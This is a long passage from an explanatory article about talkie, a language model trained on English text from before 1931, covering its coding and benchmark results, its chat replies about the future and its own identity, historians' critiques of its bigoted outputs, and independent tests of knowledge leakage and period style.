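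The number of correct attempts out of 100 would help settle this, but Levine and colleagues don't give it. If 60 had the minus sign, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers could also run the same prompt with a description that asks for a second encoding function. A model that understood the task would use the minus sign much more often for decoding than for encoding.

Harder inverses would be a stronger test. HumanEval contains one, `decode_cyclic`, in which the given function splits a text into groups of three letters and moves the first letter of each group to the end. Changing one sign doesn't undo that. Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on a huge amount of code, solved it in only 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, it would still have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

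The improvement with scale also doesn't show whether talkie understands the examples or copies them, because larger models also get better at finding a useful example in the prompt and reproducing it. A link in the announcement suggests that the example functions came from HumanEval, where some problems resemble each other. Researchers could test for copying by removing examples similar to the problem and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Until then, the safest reading is that talkie can follow the pattern of a programming language it was never trained on and sometimes adapt an example correctly. There is very little evidence that it can write a new program.

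### Teaching talkie to repair software

Others soon trained talkie on much more code. ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version of the base model fine-tuned on 100,000 records of AI agents trying to fix problems in existing programs. *ricdomolm/talkie-1930-coder* (2026), the model's page on the hosting service Featherless, gives the model's publication date as 2 May, five days after talkie's release.

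The training took 2,016 steps on eight chips, with stretches of text up to 65,536 tokens long, 32 times talkie's usual limit. If each chip processed one full stretch per step, the model trained on about a billion tokens. That is only 0.4% of its pretraining data, but far more code than fits in a prompt.

The test was a version of SWE-bench, which consists of real problems that people reported in 12 Python projects. The model has to find the fault in the project's code and fix it. People have checked a subset of 500 tasks, called Verified, and the talkie test used 446 tasks from it. As a comparison, ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, reports the same training and test for the modern twin:

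| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Modern twin | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

These are single attempts at each task, so they correspond to pass@1, a much stricter measure than pass@100. It's remarkable that a model that learned from books and newspapers published before 1931 can repair any modern software after so little training. It also came close to the twin, despite the large gap between vintage and modern models on HumanEval. The difference is about six tasks per run, with a standard error of about three tasks based on the variation between runs, so with only eight runs it could be due to chance.

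The gap may be small because fine-tuning taught both models most of what they needed, which made their earlier training less important. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Codex on 100 billion tokens. Starting from a model already trained on English made the training faster but didn't improve the final result. Another possible explanation is that talkie and the twin are both too weak for a difference to show, since it is hard to tell which of two models is better when both score very low.

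A result from the previous year suggests that the twin was weak for reasons unrelated to the 1930 cutoff. Olmedo, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and also made the two talkie models, trained a modern model with 4 billion parameters on 400,000 similar records (*mini-coder*, 2025). It solved 26.8% of the Verified tasks, compared with 4.0% for another model of that size without this training. The comparison with the twin isn't exact, because the 4-billion-parameter model had four times as many records to learn from. But that model is less than a third of the twin's size and scored more than four times as high. The twin's short pretraining on general web text probably held it back, and the same limit would apply to talkie.

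This experiment tests something different from the one in April. The fine-tuning trained talkie on plenty of modern code, so it is no longer a vintage model. The result shows that old text is a usable starting point for learning to program, but not whether talkie could have worked out programming by itself. Measuring how much the old text contributed would require giving the same training to a model with no pretraining.

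### talkie against its modern twin

A poor test score for talkie alone could come from its old text, its moderate size or its short training. Comparing it with the twin leaves only the text as an explanation. In *talkie-web-13b-base-hf*, xiaoningwang mistakenly describes a converted copy of the twin as trained only on text from before 1931, apparently because someone copied the description from talkie's page, so users have to check which model they have.

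Levine and colleagues compared vintage and modern models at many levels of compute, from about $10^{17}$ FLOPs up to the full-sized pair. They grouped the standard tests into language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. On average, talkie did worse than the twin. It scored similarly in language understanding and numeracy but clearly lower in knowledge.

The similar results, arguably the more interesting ones, suggest that a model doesn't need the web to learn how English sentences work or how to handle numbers. At least for these basic abilities, they also weigh against the worry that researchers have mistaken effects of web text for facts about language models in general.

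Part of the gap in knowledge is unsurprising, because many standard tests ask about things that didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues therefore removed the anachronistic questions, which roughly halved the gap. It is possible to work out what this implies with some invented numbers. Suppose the gap is 10 points on the full test and 5 points after removing a fifth of the questions. The gap $g$ on the removed questions must then satisfy

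$$0.2 \times g + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$$

so $g$ is 30 points. A small share of impossible questions can thus account for a large part of the difference between two models. The announcement doesn't give the real share or explain how the team chose which questions to remove.

### The rest of the gap

Levine and colleagues suspect that talkie still does worse on the remaining questions because the scanned text is of poor quality and because old books and newspapers cover different subjects from the web.

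The team's OCR experiment found that bad scans slow learning. But if training on the cleaned text reduces talkie's effective compute by about a third, the loss should be only about 1 point, using the earlier illustrative figure of 6 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Bad scans should also hurt language understanding and numeracy, where talkie was about level with the twin. They could still hurt knowledge more, because a reader can guess a damaged "the" from the words around it but not a damaged date or surname.

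The difference in subjects fits the pattern better. General knowledge tests for language models draw heavily on school and university subjects, especially science. Many web pages explain these subjects in simple terms, while a library from before 1931 has a great deal of literature and law. If this is the main cause, talkie should trail the twin most in science and least in subjects that old books cover well. Levine and colleagues don't publish results by subject, so readers can't check this.

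Further training runs could separate the two causes. A team could add artificial scanning errors to clean web text, train another twin on it, and see how far its scores fall. It could also train a twin on web pages chosen to match the subjects in talkie's corpus. Each run would cost about as much as the original, though smaller models might be enough to show the effect.

Some of the gap may also come from questions that the filter missed. A question can look timeless even though its accepted answer has changed. Textbooks in 1930, for example, gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, which biologists corrected to 46 in the 1950s. talkie would lose a point for accurately repeating the figure in its training texts. The questions' modern wording could also lower talkie's score, but probably only slightly. When *A Language Model from 1913* rewrote a common-sense test in older prose, talkie's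 score hardly changed. Standard tests also don't measure talkie's knowledge of its own period, which *Chronologic* tested in September.

The announcement doesn't discuss contamination as a possible explanation for the gap. Many standard test questions have been on the web for years, so the twin's training data may include some of them with their answers. That would make talkie seem further behind than it is. FineWeb is public, so researchers could search it for the questions and rescore both models without the ones they find.

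## What talkie says, and how readers and historians took it

Most people encountered talkie through its public chat page, and many asked it about the future. The replies made good headlines, but they are poor evidence of what people expected in 1930, and some would already have sounded dated by then.

### Steamships in 2026

A reply from talkie about the year 2026 describes a Europe with a billion inhabitants, iron railroads across the continent, and steamships that link London and New York in ten days. It also includes the prediction "Winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London." The Decoder, which reported the reply, summarizes it as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

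The oddest detail is the ten-day Atlantic crossing. The German liner Bremen crossed in under five days in July 1929, so talkie's ships of 2026 are about half as fast as the best ship of 1929. Ten days was a respectable time for a mail steamer in the 1860s. Most newspaper readers in 1930 would have known that liners were now faster, but much of talkie's training text dates from a time when ten days was considered quick.

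The Decoder also reports that when talkie was asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations were turning to peaceful pursuits. But the same answer mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe, listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints, and included the line "the spark may be applied at any moment". One could count this as a miss, because a second world war began in 1939, or as a hit, because Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, so it isn't much of a forecast. Newspapers of the 1920s covered both quarrels, so talkie could have produced the names without predicting anything.

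Landymore describes a different prediction that another user received, in which a new world war breaks out in 1936, people use flying machines for everyday transport, and by 1999 "the sun will have ceased to shine". Such contradictions are normal, because the chat software usually draws each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, and each draw affects everything after it. Suppose talkie has a 70% chance of starting its answer with "no". About three users in ten will then get something else, perhaps a prophecy of war, and they are the ones most likely to post a screenshot. Someone who wanted to know which answer the model gives most often would have to ask many times and count the replies. Even that wouldn't be a reliable test of foresight, because talkie's corpus contains some details of the Second World War.

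Talkie's makers got a reply that called talking pictures, the invention the model is named after, "overrated" and predicted that they "will never replace silent films, but may supplement them". Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by the end of 1930, so this view was also a few years out of date.

### What year talkie thinks it is

For his Res Obscura essay, Breen asked 100 separate copies of talkie "what year is it?", and the median answer was around 1860. When asked for the current president, talkie sometimes answered Herbert Hoover, which is right for 1930. Another time it answered James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln to succeed him, which fits only the winter of 1860–61.

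Part of the reason is that the model isn't given the date. Commercial chatbots usually start each conversation with a system prompt, standing instructions that often include the current date. In a tweet quoted by Landymore, Duvenaud explained that talkie has no system prompt and that such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their own cutoff.

The dates in the corpus probably don't explain a median as early as 1860, since Harvard's volumes cluster around the turn of the century. Breen points to the conversational training, which used books such as Beadle's etiquette guide of 1859. He thinks the base model has plenty of information about the 1920s, but the chat model has a Victorian persona. This is plausible, and one could easily check it by giving the base model the opening of a letter, having it fill in the date a few hundred times, and seeing whether the median moves towards 1900.

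The influence of those manuals is clearest in talkie's answers about manners. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* prints its advice to a gentleman calling on a lady. He should come between two and six on a weekday afternoon, send up his card, and leave after a few minutes if she doesn't come down. He may call once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. This advice is much more coherent than the picture of 2026, presumably because the model trained on many pages of similar advice.

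No such pages exist about 2026, so the model can only continue the question the way its texts, which span many decades, usually treat the distant future. When Breen asked about the far future, it replied about Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial", which he thought matched the religious outlook of the late 19th century. The answer about a second world war must come from text written after 1918, while the ten-day crossing fits text from half a century earlier. Both answers sound equally confident, but no single person in 1930 held that mixture of views.

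The same blending occurs when talkie describes itself. A reply posted under the title *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?* describes a man born in Virginia in 1856, of Scottish descent through his father, who went to Princeton and studied law. These details are close to Woodrow Wilson's, but the man in the reply has spent most of his life in Massachusetts and never married, whereas Wilson made his career in New Jersey and married twice. The reply reads like a biographical dictionary entry with some details swapped. Breen asked 70 copies for their profession, age and home. The answers mostly described men, a surprising number of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist, "Gentleman" and compositor (a person who sets type).

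### Wrong facts in the right style

Talkie is also unreliable about its own period. A reader of Res Obscura asked it about the poet Wallace Stevens. Its answer was that he was born in Chelsea, Massachusetts, in 1881 and had published "several volumes of verse". Stevens was born in Reading, Pennsylvania, in 1879, and by 1930 he had published one volume, *Harmonium*. The reader could forgive the wrong birthplace but thought the extra volumes were an anachronism that defeated the purpose of the model, since Stevens's second book came out in 1936. That criticism is probably too harsh, because the phrase is common in reference books and the model could have generated it without any knowledge of the later books. The answer shows poor recall but is weak evidence that later text leaked into the training data.

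On the project's live feed, a Gizmodo writer who follows cricket saw talkie describe an 1882 match between England and Australia and concluded that the match had never happened. The article's reasoning is shaky because it assumes the two countries played only one Test that year, when they also played several in Sydney and Melbourne. The writer's second try is better evidence that talkie gets facts wrong, since talkie's account of the match at the Oval that August, which gave rise to the Ashes, had the wrong scores and at least one player who didn't exist.

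Willison asked talkie to generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, as he does with every new model. An SVG is a picture written as computer code. Talkie replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and that "pelicans are sometimes seen fishing on horseback, on the banks of the Rhine". Its training texts predate SVGs, so it treated the request as a question about an old illustration and produced the kind of paragraph that might accompany one.

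Willison was interested in talkie mainly because an old corpus is a good way to get the copyright-free models he has long wanted, which he calls "vegan", and had little interest in 1860 or 1930 themselves. For him, Claude's part in the training spoils the chat model. Mr. Chatterbox had the same problem a month earlier, so for now anyone who wants a vegan model has to settle for one that can barely hold a conversation.

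One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that talkie shouldn't be called "vintage" because of its known leaks. This is correct by a literal reading of the announcement's definition, but a definition that strict might exclude every vintage model of any size.

### The prejudices of the corpus

Some early coverage presented the old corpus as a relief. Malwarebytes opened its article with the antisemitic output of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and asked whether a chatbot from before the internet would be nicer. Gizmodo counted talkie among the "potentially interesting and apparently harmless" AI projects. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* more accurately compared the model to an educated gentleman of the high imperial era, "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas".

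*The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) quotes racist and sexist replies from talkie. Asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, talkie answered that it would not, because "Black and white should be kept separate". Another reply calls a woman "inferior to a man intellectually". Levine and colleagues had warned in the announcement that talkie could produce offensive output, because it reflects the culture and values of its texts. After the release, the team added a second, modern model to the chat page to hide such replies behind a notice and a "Show it anyway" button. The downloadable models have no such filter.

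The three critics, all doctoral students in history or computer science, think the problems start with the corpus. It contains what publishers printed in English and libraries later scanned, so white, male and well-off writers probably dominate it. Farr says she met Levine and Radford five months before the release and asked what the corpus would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. She says they showed only vague interest. Polay and colleagues want the team to release the data and to design future models with archivists and historians.

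They also criticise the team for not training the model out of its bigotry. The team had described that as putting "their thumb on the scale", and the critics answer that the choice of texts had already done so. The team has the better case here. A version of talkie that politely rejected segregation would give a false picture of what it read, and would be no use to a historian studying the racism of the 1920s. But a single confident "I would not" is misleading because it suggests unanimity, when the English-language print of the time also included W. E. B. Du Bois, the *Chicago Defender* and a large suffrage press. One screenshot can't show whether talkie ever gives their side. The critics suggest replacing the present notice with one that describes the reply as a narrow and incomplete view of the past, which would take the team almost no effort.

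The demand for a representative corpus is harder to meet because, as Polay and colleagues acknowledge, the handwritten, ephemeral and multilingual sources it would need don't exist in machine-readable form. Two of their other points are weaker. They say the announcement assertively claims predictive powers, but it describes its forecasting test as "an early attempt". They also worry that a capable successor would attract gamblers on prediction markets, but a model with a 1930 cutoff wouldn't help anyone bet on next month's news. At most, the methods used to build it might be useful for that.

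### Breen's case for a new field

Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) featured this critique in July, after featuring Breen's much more hopeful essay in May. Breen, who tested talkie for its makers as an unpaid volunteer, expects models like it to be part of an entirely new field of humanistic research by the 2030s. He argues that academics underrate how humanistic AI research already is. In his view, language models are themselves historical texts, because even an ordinary chatbot was trained on Sanskrit commentaries and Victorian advertisements as well as Reddit.

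He ranks the possible uses, starting with the worst. Vintage models can't replace primary sources, though they may offer new ways into them. Nor can anyone really "chat with Abraham Lincoln". A modern chatbot playing Lincoln is still a modern chatbot. A vintage model's voice is more authentic, but it has no access to Lincoln's private thoughts either, so its answer to a question about his depression will be historical fiction.

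The first proposal Breen thinks could work is a more careful version of the same idea. Researchers could train a vintage model further on everything by Athanasius Kircher, a 17th-century Jesuit who wrote about almost every subject, and ask it about volcanoes or magnetism. They would be looking for the period's "mental furniture", meaning the authorities a writer cites by reflex and the things he asserts that no modern scholar would. This is one of the safer proposals because they could check the answers against Kircher's books.

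Another proposed use is asking counterfactual questions, such as asking a model with a 1911 cutoff how likely a world war is. Breen also suggests using period texts to give the model different voices. If a few etiquette manuals can make talkie sound like someone in a Victorian parlour, records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, might make the same base model talk like an 18th-century witness, and herbals like an apothecary. This would cost far less than training a new base model for each voice.

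Simulations with many characters are at the top of the list. Breen imagines a thousand ordinary French people of the late 18th century, built from parish registers, wills and court testimony, debating whether to overthrow the monarchy. He also suggests retrying the 1925 Scopes trial, over the teaching of evolution, with different jurors from the same county. He says the first simulation would be a "structured speculation about the space of possible Frances" and wouldn't show what happened in 1789.

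This is the most exciting of his proposals and the hardest to check. If the simulated peasants vote to keep the king, the result could reflect the real France, the selection of wills that survived, or the model's tendency to agree with the previous speaker. His idea of rerunning debates in Congress and Parliament seems a better place to start, because the members left plenty of papers and their real votes are on record. In a September essay, *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) proposes a different kind of project, in which historians would work with the newest general models, GPT-6 and Opus 5.5. He puts most weight on choosing problems whose solutions someone can clearly prove or disprove, which would rule out the simulated France.

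The field may be starting anyway. *BodleianLLM*, a page from Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, describes the library's project to train open language models on cultural heritage data for humanities research.

### Texts and minds

Breen opens his essay by inviting readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". A commenter on Res Obscura objected that talkie is obviously nothing like that. Breen replied that the phrase described hypothetical future versions, which might learn from manuscripts and many more languages. The commenter still thought it was a stretch, because only about 20% of the world's people could read in 1900 and about 12% in 1800, and adding more newspapers would not recover what the rest thought.

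Some social scientists hope for even more than Breen does. According to *History LLMs*, Varnum and colleagues think models of this kind can encode the "cultural, psychological, and normative patterns of past societies". *Time Machine Experiments* says they discuss using such models as stand-ins for people psychologists can no longer question.

A reply from talkie is many steps removed from a mind in 1900. People wrote down a small part of what they thought, publishers printed a small part of that, libraries kept and scanned some of it, and the model learned its patterns imperfectly. Chat training then brought out one persona among many. Breen himself subtitled a February essay "Most of human nature is never written down", according to the Breen archive page. *TimeCapsule* (2026), a paper on using a historical model's inventions to interpret the past, cautiously treats a model's "knowledge"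 as only a metaphor for statistics about text. The title of Thierry Poibeau's book on the philosophy of language models, *Les mots sans les choses* (2026), or "words without things", fits this worry well.

The model may still be useful for studying minds, but someone has to check it against evidence of what people thought. That is difficult for 1860, when nobody ran surveys, but a little easier for the 1920s, when the sociologist Emory Bogardus was asking Americans which nationalities and races they would accept as neighbours or relatives by marriage. It would be interesting if talkie's answers varied in the same way as theirs, provided Bogardus's published results weren't in its corpus.

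The wording of a prompt also affects talkie's answer. Breen found that asking for a poem in a modern tone moved talkie towards the 1920s, and it even presented the poem as published in the *New York Times*. Asking for an 18th-century tone produced a more traditional rhyme scheme, but attempts to go back further mostly failed, probably for lack of text. Asking whether there will be a "second world war" can also influence the answer, since the phrase already treats the war of 1914 as the first of a series. Users could ask the same question in several period wordings and trust only what stays constant. Naming a year in the prompt may not help much, since *Chronologic* found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

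### Sloan's Shannon test

Sloan proposed a test that depends less on whose views the model represents. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed in his MIT master's thesis that electric circuits follow the logic of the 19th-century mathematician George Boole. Sloan asked whether talkie, or a larger successor, could find the same connection.

Boole had turned logic into a kind of algebra, in which each letter is either true (1) or false (0). In today's notation, $AB$ is true only if both $A$ and $B$ are, and $A + B$ is true if at least one of them is. Now let each letter stand for a switch, with 1 for closed, so that current can pass. Two switches one after the other pass current only if both are closed, which is $AB$. Two switches side by side pass it if either is closed, which is $A + B$. An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit by simplifying a formula:

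$$AB + AC = A(B + C)$$

The circuit on the left has four switches and the one on the right has three, but they pass current in exactly the same cases. Digital computers are based on this correspondence.

Sloan argues that if someone could coax a vintage model into making the connection without giving it away, that would be evidence that today's models might make equally powerful connections at the frontier of knowledge. If no amount of coaxing got a big talkie anywhere near it, that would "raise questions about this whole game plan". He thinks this test is more reasonable than Hassabis's, because noticing that one thing is also another seems closer to what language models do well than rebuilding physics, and science could use many more such insights. The connection was also within reach before 1931, since the philosopher Charles Peirce had sketched it in a private letter in 1886.

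Sloan then asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in any way to Boole's logic. "I think not," it replied, because the propositions of logic "do not admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity".

Sloan calls this an unfair test, since talkie wasn't trained to work through problems by long chains of trial and error, as newer models are. In another way, his question was too easy. It named both halves of the discovery, so a "yes" would have shown very little, just like a good answer to the elevator question in the general relativity test. Sloan also doubts that language was all Shannon needed, because Shannon worked with real, tangled circuits.

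If a big talkie never found Shannon's idea, that would be less worrying now than it seemed in April, because AI models have since made discoveries at the frontier, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May. The failure would mainly be evidence about that model's size and training. A success would still be informative if the prompt left out the answer. One could give the model a tangled circuit of switches and ask for an equivalent circuit with fewer switches, without mentioning Boole, and then, as Evans suggested for such tests, count the hints it needs before it uses algebra.

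## Independent tests, June to September 2026

Between June and September 2026, three outside research groups ran large tests of talkie. Two compared it with other models on hundreds or thousands of questions, which gives a better idea of how often it is right than a single reply posted online. The third measured how a session with talkie changed people's views of the past.

### A smaller model with stricter tuning

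On 2 June, Xiaoxi Luo of the University of Waterloo and seven colleagues published *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), later revised and renamed *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters, a little over half as many as talkie. Nearly 98% of its 54-billion-token corpus comes from the Harvard collection that talkie's developers also credit. Luo and colleagues used only Harvard volumes with OCR quality scores above 92 out of 100, while the collection averages about 88. This gave them cleaner text but much less of it, so they trained on the corpus about 2.6 times, for 140 billion tokens in total. Training took about 30% as much computation as talkie's, estimated at six FLOPs per parameter per token.

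They were stricter than talkie's developers about conversational training. Each reply in their training examples may contain only words and numbers from one passage of an old book, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". If a passage from a gardening manual recommends pruning roses in March, the reply can't mention February or use the word "optimal" unless the passage does. A program discards any reply that breaks this rule.

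The team made two sets of examples. The small one has 1,000 pairs of questions and replies, with the questions written by Claude Opus, and 30 longer dialogues. Half of the dialogues use replies taken word for word from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864. For the large set, of 287,860 pairs, the team trained TypewriterLM itself to write a question for each old reply, and used modern software only to filter the results. The rule can't keep out everything modern, since a modern idea can often be put in old words, but it is much stricter than having Claude choose between talkie's answers.

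On 263 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the version trained on the large set did not differ significantly from talkie's chat model on three of four measures, though a test with so few instructions could easily miss a moderate difference. The version trained on the small set did significantly worse than the chat model on all four. The large-set result still suggests that talkie's developers could have relied less on modern models without making the chat model much worse at following instructions.

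### Recall before and after the cutoff

Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT, a test of historical models' knowledge, from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to the 21st centuries. They took 2,344 events and dropped the 196 whose descriptions contained a year. They then tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on the rest and kept the 1,744 events that it could date and explain. Of these, 719 fall before talkie's cutoff and 1,025 after it.

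Each model gets a description of an event and has to explain what it was and when it happened. Gemini then judges the answer by two measures. The strict measure requires the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed measure doesn't require the year. A correct answer counts as recall if the event happened before the cutoff and as leakage if it happened later.

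| Model | Recall, strict | Recall, relaxed | Leakage, strict | Leakage, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

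talkie's chat model is far ahead of the others on recall. It is also twelve times as good as its own base model by the strict measure, although conversational training is supposed to teach a model how to answer and not what happened in 1848.

Most of the gain probably comes from learning how to answer. A base model often fails to answer a question at all, and it then scores zero whatever it learned in pretraining. This effect can be large. TypewriterLM's relaxed score more than tripled after training on a small set of examples, which can't cover more than a few of the 576 events before its cutoff. The surprise measurements also fit this explanation, because surprise at descriptions of old events is slightly higher for talkie's chat model than for its base model. One would expect it to be lower if the training had taught the model a lot of history.

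But talkie's strict score rose more steeply than TypewriterLM's, and its training could have taught it some facts. The examples came partly from encyclopedias, which contain many dates. Claude also judged talkie's answers and may have rated those with the right year higher, and in the last stage Claude wrote half of each conversation. If Claude mentioned that the Crimean War began in 1853, talkie could have learned the date, and the leakage test wouldn't detect this because the event is older than the cutoff. Putting a few solved questions in the base model's prompt would easily separate the two explanations. If its score then came close to 34.5%, the base model already had the knowledge.

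### What low leakage proves

The chat model gave no fully correct answers about the 1,025 later events, which is good evidence against massive leakage. Its true rate of fully correct answers is probably below 0.29%, because at that rate it would have only a 5% chance of giving none in 1,025 questions.

This is the rate at which talkie can recall later events, however, and a model can't recall everything in its corpus. talkie misses about two thirds of the events before 1931, even though its corpus must cover most of them. Suppose it recalls later events equally badly when its corpus covers them equally well. The share of later events with that kind of coverage could then be as high as

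$$\frac{0.29\%}{34.5\%} \approx 0.8\%$$

That is still low, but leaked text rarely gives an event that kind of coverage. The Crimean War appears in thousands of old books, while an event of 1936 might appear in two misdated magazines. A model of talkie's size could easily fail to recall the date from so little text, though the text might still affect its forecasts. The test is therefore good at ruling out a corpus full of later history but poor at detecting a few stray documents. It is even less informative for the smaller models. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage by either measure, but by the strict measure it also answered no questions about its own period correctly.

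The test also missed known leaks. Levine and colleagues had acknowledged in April that talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. In an earlier run of HISTORY-EVENT, the chat model correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, but described it as a bill to set up a national economic council. The final count doesn't include that answer, so the figure of zero depends partly on chance. Conversely, some of the nine or so answers that counted as leaks by the relaxed measure could be lucky guesses.

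An average over all later events also makes it harder to see leakage about the 1930s and 1940s, where it is most likely. The 1,025 events run to 2025, and a misdated book is unlikely to describe the 2008 financial crisis. A separate figure for those two decades would be more useful to anyone testing talkie's forecasts.

### Leaks from misdated serials

Luo and colleagues could also search their own corpus for the source of a leak, which outsiders can't do with talkie's. TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918. The team found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The team's filter went by that starting year, so a volume printed after the First World War passed as a book from 1882. (The volume dates the republic to October, so the model got the month wrong even with the answer in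 its corpus.)

The same mistake let much later text into the training data of an early version of TypewriterLM, which explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The source was probably a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which has been published since 1789. The team has not yet found the source of another leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

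talkie's developers drew on the same collection, so the same volumes may have reached their filter. A filter that looks for modern phrases had a good chance of catching the House journal, with its "civil rights movement". It would have had more trouble with a report on mineral resources from 1934, which consists mostly of tonnages and prices.

### School science and common sense

Luo and colleagues also gave the base models two standard multiple-choice tests, ARC and HellaSwag. ARC consists of school science questions in an easy and a hard set. In HellaSwag, the model reads a description of the start of an everyday activity and picks the most sensible of four endings. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

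| Base model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

talkie is the best of the historical models here. But on HellaSwag it only just beats GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about an eighth of its parameters, and it is well behind Qwen3-4B, a modern model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luo and colleagues conclude that it is hard to build a competitive model from old text alone. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the age of the text, because the models also differ in size, in computation and in how clean their text was. talkie's modern twin would have been a better comparison, and the team didn't test it.

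The team tested whether the questions put models trained on old texts at a disadvantage. HellaSwag takes its descriptions from modern web text, so a model might fail because a question mentions something unfamiliar, such as a skateboard, or because it is written in a modern style. To separate these causes, the team first removed questions about modern subjects, leaving 5,362 of 10,042, on topics like cooking, fishing and family life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote some of these in older prose set before 1800, changing "baking cookies", for example, to "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 usable questions.

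Removing the modern subjects barely changed the scores. talkie gained the most, rising from 49.8% to 51.2%. Rewriting the questions had a larger effect. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained about 4 points, while GPT-2 XL lost 7 and Qwen3-4B lost 12. Style evidently affects results on such tests, because if the rewritten questions were simply easier or harder than the originals, all the scores would have moved in the same direction.

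talkie was the exception. Its score rose by only about 1 point, to 52.3%, which could be chance. Its corpus runs to 1930, so modern prose is probably less foreign to it than to a model that stops in 1900, and prose from before 1800 may be a little old for it. On the rewritten questions it nearly caught up with Qwen3-4B, which scored 54.0%, but that was almost entirely because Qwen got worse. A historian could take this as a good result for talkie, since old prose is what it is for. It doesn't suggest that talkie's common sense is better than the original test indicated.

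### Surprise curves need a control

HISTORY-EVENT includes a version of the April surprise test, with similar results. Surprise rises around each historical model's cutoff, while a modern model's curve stays roughly flat. The scored text exaggerates the rise because it ends with a sentence such as "This took place in 1975". Those digits produce high surprise in a model whose training data hardly ever uses 1975 as a year, whatever the event was.

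*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows that a careful control can reveal much more. Its model, also called Lüshi-1840, is a classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 books that Liu selected as written before 1840. The test text is a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. It records events year by year from 1645 to 1911 in fairly uniform official prose, so it varies much less than a set of newspaper summaries.

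Liu then divides the model's surprise at each group of events $S$ by that of a modern model:

$$r(S) = \frac{\text{bits per character for the historical model}}{\text{bits per character for the modern model}}$$

Years that are harder to describe raise both models' figures, so the ratio between them stays about the same. For events up to 1820 the ratio was 0.96, meaning Lüshi-1840 needed slightly fewer bits per character than the modern model. For events after 1840 it needed 6.11 bits per character against the modern model's 4.60, a ratio of 1.33. The ratio therefore rose by a factor of $1.33 / 0.96$, or about 1.38. Four other modern models had factors between 0.99 and 1.01.

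A model of old Chinese might predict late Qing prose poorly for reasons other than the cutoff, so Liu trained two smaller models of the same design to test whether the cutoff caused the rise. One was trained on the corpus that ends in 1840, and the other on the same corpus plus 2.7% more text, mainly court records of the later reigns. For every decade up to the 1810s, the two models predicted the text almost equally well, but their results diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The factor was 1.33 without the extra records and 1.16 with them.

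Later events were relatively more surprising even to a model trained on the later records, so the missing records accounted for only about half of the rise. Liu can't fully explain the rest, though the later records are thinner than the earlier ones and the modern model may have better knowledge of the late Qing. Some of the rise after 1930 in talkie's results might likewise remain in a version trained on text up to 1950. Training such a version, with everything else the same, would be the best way to find out how much.

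The year in which the curve starts to rise can also be misleading. Lüshi-1840's curve starts to rise around 1820 because the corpus lacks the official records of the reign that began then, which weren't compiled until 1856. The curve depends on the period a model's training texts cover, which can end well before the nominal cutoff. Liu also found a similar curve in a model that was originally built for modern Chinese and has no known cutoff.

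A rising curve also doesn't show that a corpus is clean. In Liu's first attempt, a program dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus mostly ended in 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century text. The surprise test didn't reveal any of this text, but a list of Qing reign names up to 1840 did, because the model continued it with the next name.

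### Chronologic and its two scores

*Chronologic*, published in September, tests whether a model can answer as a particular kind of person from the past would have, which a historian would want from talkie in addition to facts and dates. Its authors include Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens, who together wrote the GPT-1914 study. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks, novels and English-language books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

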